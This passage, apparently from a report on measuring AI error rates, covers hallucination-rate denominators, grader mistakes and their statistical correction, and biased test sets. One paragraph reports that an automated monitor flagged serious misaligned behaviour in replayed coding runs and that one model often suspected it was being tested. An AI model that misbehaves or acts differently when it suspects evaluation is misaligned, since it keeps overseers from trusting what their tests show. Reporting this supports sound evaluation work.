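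Errors also differ in seriousness. A wrong middle name and a wrong drug dose each count as one error unless the developer grades them by severity. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, a model gets no credit for a task if its document contains a "material hallucination", even when it meets every other criterion. A law firm would probably apply the same rule, since one invented precedent can ruin a filing. But someone has to decide what is material, and a developer can lower its reported rate by setting a stricter threshold for what counts. It would be safer to publish the rate for all errors next to the rate for serious ones, along with the rule that separates them.

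### The denominator in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark Anthropic used to test Mythos 5.1 for factual errors, also comes from Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Each question has one short answer. The model cannot search the web, and its instructions tell it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

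$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, then, the model failed to answer 43 correctly, and 86% of those, or 37, were wrong answers. The benchmark's net score confirms this: Artificial Analysis listed it as 20, and 57 minus 37 is 20. The other six were abstentions or partially correct answers. Anyone who wants to know how often GPT-5.5 hallucinated on this test can choose from three figures:

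| What the rate measures | Calculation | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among questions it did not answer correctly | 37 of 43 | 86% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 37 of 100 | 37% |
| Wrong answers among those it attempted (ignoring partially correct ones) | 37 of 94 | 39% |

Two of these have counterparts in diagnostic testing. If we treat an attempt to answer as a positive test result and knowing the answer as the condition, the 86% is roughly a false-positive rate, or one minus specificity. It measures how often the model answers when it doesn't know the answer. The 39%, the chance that an answer the model has given is wrong, is one minus the positive predictive value. The analogy is imperfect because nobody can observe what a model knows. Artificial Analysis infers it from the response, so a model that could have answered correctly but abstained counts as not knowing.

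The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 39% and 64% for Grok 4. Haiku also gave wrong answers to a smaller share of all questions, about 22% compared with 39%. But it attempted so few questions that about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 50% for Grok 4. An answer from Grok 4 was therefore slightly more likely to be correct.

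The December 2026 results show the same contrast. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between those figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong, but its hallucination rate is about 57% because that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, and the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B was first on an earlier Artificial Analysis list, at 1%. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can reach such a low rate by declining to answer almost all of them.

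The hallucination rate can also rise sharply when the number of wrong answers hardly changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Part of the nine-point increase in the hallucination rate came from its denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, which shrinks as accuracy rises.

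Artificial Analysis publishes its formula, which is a reasonable way to measure whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. "Hallucination rate" is still a poor name for it, because most people take it to mean the share of answers that are wrong. Even writers who specialise in AI misread it. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divided 86 by 57 and reported that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 confidently wrong answers for every correct one. The true ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65. Publishing the number of responses with each of the four grades would prevent this mistake and let readers calculate whichever rate they need. These counts are the equivalent of STARD's two-by-two table, and developers should publish them for any test on which a model can abstain.

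### The same models on Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs another well-known hallucination leaderboard. It asks models to summarise documents and divides the number of summaries containing hallucinations by the total number of summaries, according to the definition quoted in TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. The model is given the document, so the test measures whether it adds things that are not there. The model needs very little knowledge of the world, and a summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in the document would pass.

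In August 2025 Vectara's rate was 1.4% for GPT-5 and 4.8% for Grok 4. Three months later, AA-Omniscience gave 81% for GPT-5 at high effort and 64% for Grok 4. The rates differ by a factor of more than ten, and the order of the two models is reversed. Neither result casts doubt on the other. A company that wants to summarise its own contracts should look at a test like Vectara's, and someone who asks a chatbot about tax law without a search tool should look at one like AA-Omniscience. (Vectara has since moved to a new set of documents, as CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* notes, so the 2025 rates are of historical interest only.)

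Readers also need to know whether a high number is good. For Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic tested input hallucination with prompts that asked for an unavailable tool or referred to missing context. The model avoided hallucinating on 89.5% of the first kind and 91.8% of the second, so its hallucination rates were about 10.5% and 8.2%. Mashable's *Anthropic* (2026) incorrectly reported that companies like Anthropic were "recording input hallucination rates around 90 percent". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* correctly reported that, on one of the two tests, Opus 4.7 had the lowest hallucination rate of the models Anthropic compared.

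Mashable's article contained evidence of its own mistake. It described 89.5% as "beating" the 84.8% of another Claude model, which makes no sense for a failure rate, and then called Anthropic's rates of about 90% similar to OpenAI's 5.8% and 10.9%. The correct figures really are close to OpenAI's, but only by coincidence, because OpenAI was counting responses that contained incorrect information and Anthropic was counting reactions to prompts designed to trip the model up. The reporter should have noticed the mistake. But some of Anthropic's measures of honesty are better when high and others when low, and developers could make such mistakes much less likely with labels such as "failed on 10.5% of prompts."

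### How a grader's mistakes change the rate

After defining what counts as an error, developers usually have another model find the errors, because people are slow and expensive. This grader also makes mistakes, and it can be treated as a diagnostic test whose target condition is a wrong answer. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it marks wrong, and its specificity is the share of right answers it marks right.

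Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 2% of which are wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%.

| | Answer is wrong | Answer is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marks it wrong | 160 | 294 | 454 |
| Grader marks it right | 40 | 9,506 | 9,546 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The developer would publish an error rate of 4.5%, more than double the true rate. Nearly two-thirds of the "errors" behind it are right answers that the grader marked wrong. In general, if $p$ is the true error rate, the grader marks wrong a fraction $\text{sensitivity} \times p$ of all answers because they are wrong, and another fraction $(1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$ by mistake. The apparent rate is the sum:

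$$\text{apparent rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

When errors are rare, the second term dominates, so even a perfect model would appear to have an error rate of 3% with this grader. False alarms therefore inflate the apparent rate most for the best models. When errors are common, the ones the grader misses matter more. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true error rate of 13%, so the apparent rate is too high below that rate and too low above it.

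False alarms also shrink the relative differences between models. If an old model's true error rate is 4% and a new one's is 1%, this grader would report 6.1% and 3.8%, making a 75% reduction look like a 38% reduction. OpenAI did not name a grader for the reductions it published for GPT-5.5 Instant. If the grader made the same mistakes on both models, and false alarms were as common as in this example, the true reductions could have been much larger. A grader that was more lenient towards the new model would have made the reductions look larger than they were.

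### Correcting the rate

If a developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{\text{apparent rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), which is 2%, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to help epidemiologists estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test. The correction works when the grader is better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%.

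At low error rates, the formula needs very accurate inputs. With the same apparent rate and sensitivity, assuming a specificity of 98% gives a corrected rate of 3.3%, assuming 96% gives 0.7%, and assuming 95% gives a negative rate. To know the specificity to within one percentage point, the developer would need people to check about 1,100 right answers.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to model graders and adds a confidence interval. The interval allows for chance variation in both the test set and the smaller calibration set, which contains answers that both people and the grader have marked. (Lee and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive case, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa.) They ran each simulation 10,000 times, with 1,000 test answers, 200 calibration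 answers and a grader that passed 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. An ordinary 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

They also tried the method on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a tenth of the human votes used for calibration, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models they tested. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which might be narrow enough to show which of two very different models people prefer but would be useless for measuring an error rate of 4%.

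Lee and colleagues then asked whether the effort is worthwhile. A developer that has paid people to mark some answers could calculate the error rate from those answers alone, without a grader. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they examined was good enough to beat this simpler method, although the best, Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did beat it. Picking the response that people prefer is partly a matter of taste, and graders may do better when checking facts. Even so, their formula shows that a grader must be very accurate to help when errors are rare. At a true error rate of 2%, it needs a sensitivity and specificity of just over 98% before it improves on human marking of the same number of answers.

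So a developer with a very low error rate and a mediocre grader may do better to have people mark a random sample. It could also use the grader to sort answers for people to check. In the example above, people could check all 454 answers that the grader marked wrong and a random 1,000 of the 9,546 that it marked right. They would find 160 real errors in the first group and about four in the sample from the second. That implies about 40 errors in the whole second group, for a total of 200. The developer needs both checks. If it checked only the first group, it would report an error rate of 1.6% instead of 2%, because it would have corrected the grader's false alarms but not its missed errors. This would be discrepant resolution, which the FDA warns against.

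### Why an agreement rate is not enough

Developers that validate a grader often publish only the share of answers on which it agreed with people. That share can be high even when the grader is poor. The grader in the table judges 96.7% of answers correctly, yet the error rate it produces is more than double the true rate. A grader that marked every answer as right, like a diagnostic test that declares everybody healthy, would score even higher, at 98%.

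OpenAI used a model to grade the claims behind the 9.6% rate for GPT-5, and people who checked its work reportedly agreed with it on about 75% of claims. If that figure is right, it is not enough to correct the 9.6%. Suppose that half of the claims people checked were wrong. Each of these three graders would then agree with them 75% of the time:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the grader reports 9.6% |
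|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 19.2% |
| 55% | 95% | 9.2% |
| 59% | 91% | 1.2% |

The published rate could be half the true one, about right, or eight times too high.

Readers would also need to know how OpenAI chose the claims that people checked. If it had drawn them at random from the claims behind the 9.6% rate, 75% agreement would mean that GPT-5's error rate was at least 15.4% by the human standard. People would have disagreed with the grader on 25% of claims, but the grader marked only 9.6% as wrong. Even if people had rejected every one of those verdicts, at least 15.4% of all claims would be ones that the grader passed and people marked wrong. More likely, the checked sample contained an unusually large share of doubtful claims, which would be a sensible way to test a grader. In that case the 75% measures the grader's performance on hard cases and cannot be applied to the whole test.

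Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when errors are more common in the calibration set than in the test set, whereas several newer methods become biased. But the correction assumes that the grader is equally good at spotting errors in both sets, which is as doubtful here as it is for medical tests. A grader that catches an invented court case may well miss a subtle mistake about the same case, so a calibration set full of crude errors would overstate the grader's accuracy.

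A person who checks a model's claim about tax law with a search engine is also an imperfect reference standard, and when the two disagree, the model may be right. Calling the result "agreement" instead of "accuracy", as the FDA recommends for comparisons with an imperfect test, at least avoids overstating it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) offers a checklist that would cover most of this. Evaluators state whether and how they corrected the scores, and report the size of the calibration set. They give the grader's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and explain which sources of random variation those intervals include. They also have to justify calibrating a grader on one model and using the result for another. This concern is realistic, since Anthropic found a slight bias when Mythos 5.1 graded other Claude models. When two models are nearly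 tied, even a small bias left after correction can put the wrong one ahead.

Developers should at least report the grader's name and version, its sensitivity and specificity, and the number of answers people checked. None of this reveals anything valuable to a competitor. Correcting the error rate for the grader's mistakes can be optional, since readers can do it themselves with those numbers. They currently can't do this for AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their first grader because it matched human grading better than three other models, and in August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Google model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, citing "strong agreement with human judgment". Neither announcement gives a figure for the agreement.

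Changing the grader can move a published rate in unexpected ways. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55% and a net score of 40 for Fable 5, which works out at about 61% correct and 21% incorrect. By September, after the grader changed, the model was at 65.4% correct and 22.0% incorrect, with a hallucination rate of 63.6%. The share of wrong answers had barely moved. The new grader may have marked as correct some answers that the old one marked as partially correct. If so, more generous marking raised the hallucination rate by almost nine points, because the rate's denominator excludes correct answers. Other things could also have changed, such as how many questions Anthropic's safety filters passed to an older model.

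### Mistakes in the instructions and the answer key

A grader can only be as good as its instructions. Jackson and colleagues published theirs in full, which few developers do, and they show how many small decisions go into defining "incorrect". If the answer key has 100 million and the model answers 100.2 million, the grader should mark the answer correct because the two match to the last significant figure. If a question asks for millions of dollars, the key has 28 and the model answers 28.1 million, the grader should mark the answer only partially correct because it gives too much detail. If the model gives a software version as 1.5 and the key has 1.5.0, the grader should mark the answer incorrect, which counts as a hallucination, even though the instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete". Another example accepts 1.75 metres for a person whose height is 1.73 metres.

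These inconsistencies probably affect few questions. They would matter more for a model with an error rate of 2% than for one at 37%, and they could change how models compare if one tends to add detail and another tends to round numbers. Nobody outside Artificial Analysis could have found them without the published instructions. Developers should publish the grader's full prompt, as Jackson and colleagues did, because it is part of the reference standard.

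The answer key may also be wrong. An automated system built on GPT-5 generated AA-Omniscience's questions and answers from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous questions. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions and, among other changes, updated some that "were ambiguous or had errors". It does not say how many were faulty, so readers can't tell how much the faults had affected earlier scores. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

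Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 20 of the official answers on a 1,000-question test are wrong, a strong model that answers those 20 questions correctly and makes 10 mistakes on the rest has a measured error rate of 3%, three times its true rate. A weaker model that shares the test writers' misconceptions would get credit for them. Even a model that answered every question correctly would have a measured error rate of 2%, and could lower it only by repeating the key's mistakes.

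Looking for such faults only among the answers marked wrong would be discrepant resolution again, so a fair review would also check a random sample of the answers marked right. Ideally, the reviewers wouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the grader marked it. The developer would then publish the number of corrections in each direction and rescore every model on the revised key, including the older models it uses for comparison.

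## Which questions the rate was measured on

Even with a perfect grader and answer key, an error rate describes only the questions the developer asked. A model will almost never get the capital of France wrong, but it may often misstate the ruling in an obscure appeal. A diagnostic test's measured accuracy likewise depends on which patients were studied. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) warned that a test can look more accurate than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. They cited carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, both of which had raised early hopes and then disappointed doctors.

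### The spectrum effect

A test's accuracy can vary with the mix of people it is measured on, which researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how it arises. Many diseases come in degrees and every measurement has some error, so a test is most likely to misclassify people who are close to the cut-off. A study of severe cases and healthy volunteers includes few such people, which makes the test look more accurate. For example, a pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying a pregnant friend, than in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy.

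They also give an invented example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of his patients with coughs and sore throats have. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. From those figures the doctor would expect 78% of positive results to be right. Another study evaluated the same test in the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so only 50% of positive results would be right. The doctor used the correct prevalence both times, so adjusting for prevalence was not enough.

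The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of patients with symptoms as in studies of patients without them. But Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, in which only about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. A result from a narrow group may also be correct for that group and mislead only when somebody applies it to other people.

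### What each kind of test set can estimate

Developers measure errors on four main kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | What they can estimate | What they can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | How models compare on a fixed set of tasks | How often users meet errors, since users ask other things in other ways |
| Adversarial prompts, written to make a model fail | How well a model holds up under a given kind of pressure | How often users apply such pressure, or how the model does without it |
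| Conversations that users flagged for errors | Whether a new model still makes mistakes of a known kind | The overall error rate, or the rate of errors that users don't notice |
| A random sample of production traffic | The error rate for the average request in that period | The rate for rare uses, unless the sample is very large |

Adversarial prompts don't always produce high error rates. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Rejecting a well-known piece of propaganda may be easier for a chatbot than answering an ordinary question about yesterday's news.

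Users can only flag errors they notice, so a test set built from flagged conversations is likely to include a wrong date that contradicts the user's own diary, but probably not a plausible, invented drug interaction. A model could improve greatly on such a test set without improving at all on the errors most likely to deceive people.

An error rate measured on production traffic comes closest to what a user wants to know, but before releasing a new model, a developer can only replay requests that people sent to older ones. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, an automated monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). OpenAI warns that these rates don't directly measure safety outside the company, because customers use the model differently. The replay was also imperfect, because a language model simulated the tools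 and Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. People may also trust a better model with harder questions, which could make its error rate in use higher than in a replay.

### Testing a model on its predecessor's mistakes

A test set made up of an older model's failures can heavily favour a new one. Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 prompts, and each gets 1,000 wrong, including 300 that both get wrong.

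| | New model wrong | New model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model wrong | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Old model right | 700 | 8,300 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose an old model and a new model both have an error rate of 10%. If the developer tests the new model only on the 1,000 prompts that the old one got wrong, it finds 300 errors and can announce a 70% reduction. The test leaves out the 700 prompts on which only the new model fails. If the developer instead tested the old model only on the prompts that the new one got wrong, it would find that the old model made 70% fewer errors.

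Running the old model again on the same prompts makes the measured reduction in errors smaller, because a model's answers vary between runs and some of the old model's original errors were bad luck. If it gets 600 of the 1,000 prompts wrong this time, the new model's 300 errors are a 50% reduction. If it gets 400 wrong, the reduction is 25%. The reduction disappears only if the old model gets 300 wrong, which would mean that it is no more likely than the new one to fail on these prompts. The old model hasn't become more accurate overall. If it gets 600 of these prompts wrong, it will also get about 400 of the other 9,000 wrong, all of which it answered correctly the first time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

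A fairer test would include prompts that either model got wrong. The example has 1,700 of these, and each model fails on 1,000. A developer can't collect users' complaints about a model it hasn't released, but it can run both models on a random sample of older traffic and mark both sets of answers. It could also repeat the comparison a few months after the launch, adding complaints about the new model.

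Readers can't tell from OpenAI's published results how much this problem affects its tests on flagged conversations, because they don't know how many of the flagged errors were Sol's. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol at several reasoning settings, so it presumably ran Sol again instead of counting the original errors. Rerunning Sol would reduce the bias. The bias probably affects one of OpenAI's two measures more than the other: the share of responses that repeat the exact error a user flagged. Two equally inaccurate models often make different mistakes, and the model that made a particular mistake is the most likely to repeat it.

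The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.5 Instant, which made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on flagged conversations. In the invented example, two equally accurate models would show a gap of that size if the old one repeated about 480 of its 1,000 errors. OpenAI's improvement may still be real, since it reported an even larger reduction on high-stakes prompts, which it did not describe as earlier failures. But readers can't tell how much of the 37.3% came from the new model and how much from the choice of conversations. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what share of the flagged errors each model produced and how often that model failed when run again.

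### Reweighting and subgroups

If a developer publishes error rates for separate kinds of question, readers can combine them to match their own use:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_i \left(\text{share}_i \times \text{subgroup rate}_i\right)$$

Suppose a model gets 1% of everyday questions and 8% of legal questions wrong. If 95% of questions are everyday and 5% are legal, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8%, or 1.35%. A lawyer who asks only legal questions will see an error rate of 8%, about six times the published figure. A company whose staff ask legal questions 60% of the time and everyday questions the rest can work out that its rate will be 5.2%.

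An overall error rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the next model gets 0.9% of everyday questions and 7% of legal ones wrong, so it is better at both. If the developer tests it on a set in which 20% of the questions are legal, its overall rate is 2.1%, and it looks worse than the old model, whose overall rate was 1.35%. Anybody could spot the mistake if the developer reported the error rate for each type of question and that type's share of the test set.

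The formula also shows how little a test on flagged conversations reveals about ordinary use. If users flag one conversation in a thousand, and a model makes errors in 30% of those and in 1% of the rest, its overall error rate is about 1.03%. Halving the rate on flagged conversations lowers the overall rate to about 1.01% if the rate on the rest stays the same. The model may well have improved on the rest too, but the developer would have to test a sample of them to find out.

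Reweighting has the same weakness as the family doctor's calculation. It corrects for how common each kind of question is, but not for differences within each kind. If the legal questions in the test come from a bar exam, the 8% may not apply to a solicitor who pastes in half a contract and asks what is missing. A developer should therefore report how it chose the questions in each subgroup as well as how many there were.

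STARD's authors recommend reporting how accuracy varies between subgroups of patients, and AI developers should do the same for at least four divisions:

- Subject, because a model may be far more reliable on popular science than on tax law.
- Language, because a rate measured in English may not hold in Georgian or Lithuanian.
- Web search on or off. Without search, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. With search, it can misread a source or pick a bad one.
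- Free or paid tier, because the two often run different models or allow different amounts of reasoning.

Reporting every combination would be impractical, because ten subjects, ten languages and the two on-or-off divisions would make 400 subgroups, most with too few questions to be informative. Developers could report each division separately and add any combination they know has an unusually high error rate. A company that considers its traffic shares a trade secret could publish the subgroup rates without them, since customers who know their own mix of questions don't need the company's.

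### Legal research tools

Outside researchers have tested AI products on questions that the sellers did not choose. Several companies sell AI tools that search a database of legal documents and give the results to a language model, which writes an answer. In a 2024 preprint, a Stanford-led team quoted the sellers' descriptions of this method. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

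Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the published version of the study, and registered them in advance so they couldn't drop any after seeing the answers. Some of the questions rested on a mistaken view of the law, as a real client's might. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. According to the chart reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), the rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, by the same researchers, reports a rate above 17% for a third legal tool, Ask Practical Law AI.

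The tools did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated often. The researchers designed the questions to probe for weaknesses, so 17% and 33% are not estimates of how often a lawyer would see errors in everyday use. That matters little when testing a claim of zero hallucinations, because hallucinations on any fair set of questions are enough to refute it. LexisNexis could reply that it had promised only sound citations, and a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence beside it. Lawyers who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement probably didn't make that distinction.

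GPT-4's results show how much the questions matter. The model hallucinated 58% of the time in an earlier Stanford study and 43% in this one, according to LLRX, an online journal for legal researchers. The figures are also old, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the products have since changed. The sellers could best respond to the study by publishing current rates on a random sample of customers' questions.

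### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger test for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They chose 30 questions from real searches by their audiences, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity these questions in 14 languages, collecting the responses between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 of the responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact, without knowing which assistant had written each one.

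They found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses. Most people quote this figure, often loosely. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle took part, and its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes the figure as the share of cases in which assistants "misrepresent news content". But the most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, and the journalists counted a response with no sources as having a significant sourcing issue even if everything in it was true. Significant accuracy problems, the nearest equivalent to a hallucination rate, affected 20% of responses.

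The 45% average also gives each assistant equal weight. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, mainly because of its sourcing, while the other three had rates of 30% to 37%. If 80% of users' news questions went to ChatGPT, which had a rate of 36%, and the rest were split equally among the other three assistants, the average would be about 38%.

The rates varied just as much by question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of responses to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The rate averaged about 15% for the six easiest questions and about 44% for the six hardest. The questions all came from real searches, and nobody chose them to trip up the assistants. Another team could have used the same method with a different 30 questions and reported a very different overall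 rate.

The EBU is unusually open about how its choices could have affected the result. It favoured questions that the broadcasters had published articles about, and lifted the technical blocks that many broadcasters use to keep assistants off their sites, which may have made the task easier. It had to pick the questions well in advance, so few were about stories that were still changing quickly. Each prompt also began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would include.

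The study also gives a good example of comparing results over time. In an earlier BBC study, 51% of responses had significant issues. In the new study, the share for the BBC alone, on measures common to both rounds, was 37%. The new overall figure of 45% covers 22 broadcasters, and comparing it with the earlier 51% would suggest only a small improvement.

The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026, and people still cite the old results. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in July, cited the 45% figure and dated it correctly. By then the ChatGPT model in the study, GPT-4o, was several generations old. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started its own series of chatbot tests with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, but a different test can't show whether the EBU's figures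 have improved.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

A commercial prediction model in medicine also performed worse when outsiders tested it. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, sold hundreds of American hospitals a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually report the accuracy of such a model as the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

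Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, which also reports that Epic disputed the study. The gap between this result and Epic's own doesn't necessarily mean that Epic miscalculated. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. The two evaluations therefore used different reference standards as well as different patients.

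Later studies found that the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests, from slightly worse than chance to the top of Epic's own range. A 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three studies and found 0.65. Someone who saw only Epic's figures would have had no reason to expect these results.

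In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. This time, later testing supported the company's reported figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 patient visits. False alarms were still common. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

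These results also show the spectrum effect. At MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, 20% of the model's alarms were right, compared with 13% at Michigan, even though sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth (1.8% of the visits analysed, against 4.1%). This was because the model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. With equal specificity, a smaller share of MetroHealth's alarms would have been right. A third hospital with only one of these results could have badly misjudged how the model would perform, even if it knew its own sepsis rate. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients, and a law firm or bank that buys a language model would be wise to test it on its own questions.

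### The privacy objection

Privacy is a serious reason for developers to be wary of measuring errors on production traffic. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and unannounced business deals, and a person or another model has to read the conversation to check an answer. Removing names isn't always enough, since the remaining details can identify the user.

OpenAI has already accepted some of this risk. It tests models on flagged conversations and automatically monitors all of Astra's traffic that involves tools for misaligned behaviour. Fact-checking a random sample of conversations would go a little further, because the users sampled, unlike those who flag an error, would not have invited the company to look. The company could limit the sample to users who have agreed to it. Volunteers may ask different questions from everyone else, but the company could correct part of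 that difference by reweighting the results to match the subjects in its overall traffic.

Using a model as the grader reduces the number of people who see private conversations, but a grader with web access may put a user's personal details into a search engine, and somebody still has to check a sample of its work. The developer could do that check on conversations from volunteers or employees. It could also write new prompts that resemble real ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine. Invented prompts protect users best, but they may not include the typing errors, missing context and odd requests that cause models to make errors.

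Hospitals face the same objection with records that are at least as sensitive. In the 2026 sepsis study, an ethics board at each site approved the research and waived patient consent because the risk was minimal. Each site analysed its own records, and the researchers combined only the results, so no patient data passed between hospitals. An AI developer could likewise analyse conversations on its own systems and publish only counts. By default, it doesn't answer to an ethics board of that kind, so it would need some other independent check on how it used the conversations.

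Privacy is a good reason not to publish the prompts, but developers can still publish the error rate because it reveals nothing about any individual. Privacy is a stronger objection to letting outsiders verify the rate, because they would have to read the conversations. Even then, an auditor could inspect a sample on the developer's premises without taking any of it away.

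## When the model answers and when it abstains

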